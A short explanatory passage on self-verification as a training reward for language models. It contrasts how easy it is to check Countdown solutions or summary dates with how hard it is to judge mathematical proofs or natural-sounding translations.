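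He and colleagues also point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system that uses the results of self-verification as rewards in mathematics, although its implementation differs. Results on Countdown are weak evidence for such a system if it has to judge written proofs, because a single unjustified step can invalidate a long proof, and finding that step may require much of the understanding needed to write the proof.

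Open-ended tasks include both easy and difficult checks. Comparing the dates in a summary with those in the council notice is easy, like checking a Countdown solution, as long as the judge is told to look at the dates. Judging whether a translation sounds natural is harder because it can't be broken into a few definite steps, and a model that is poor at recognising natural phrasing may approve an awkward phrase it wrote itself.
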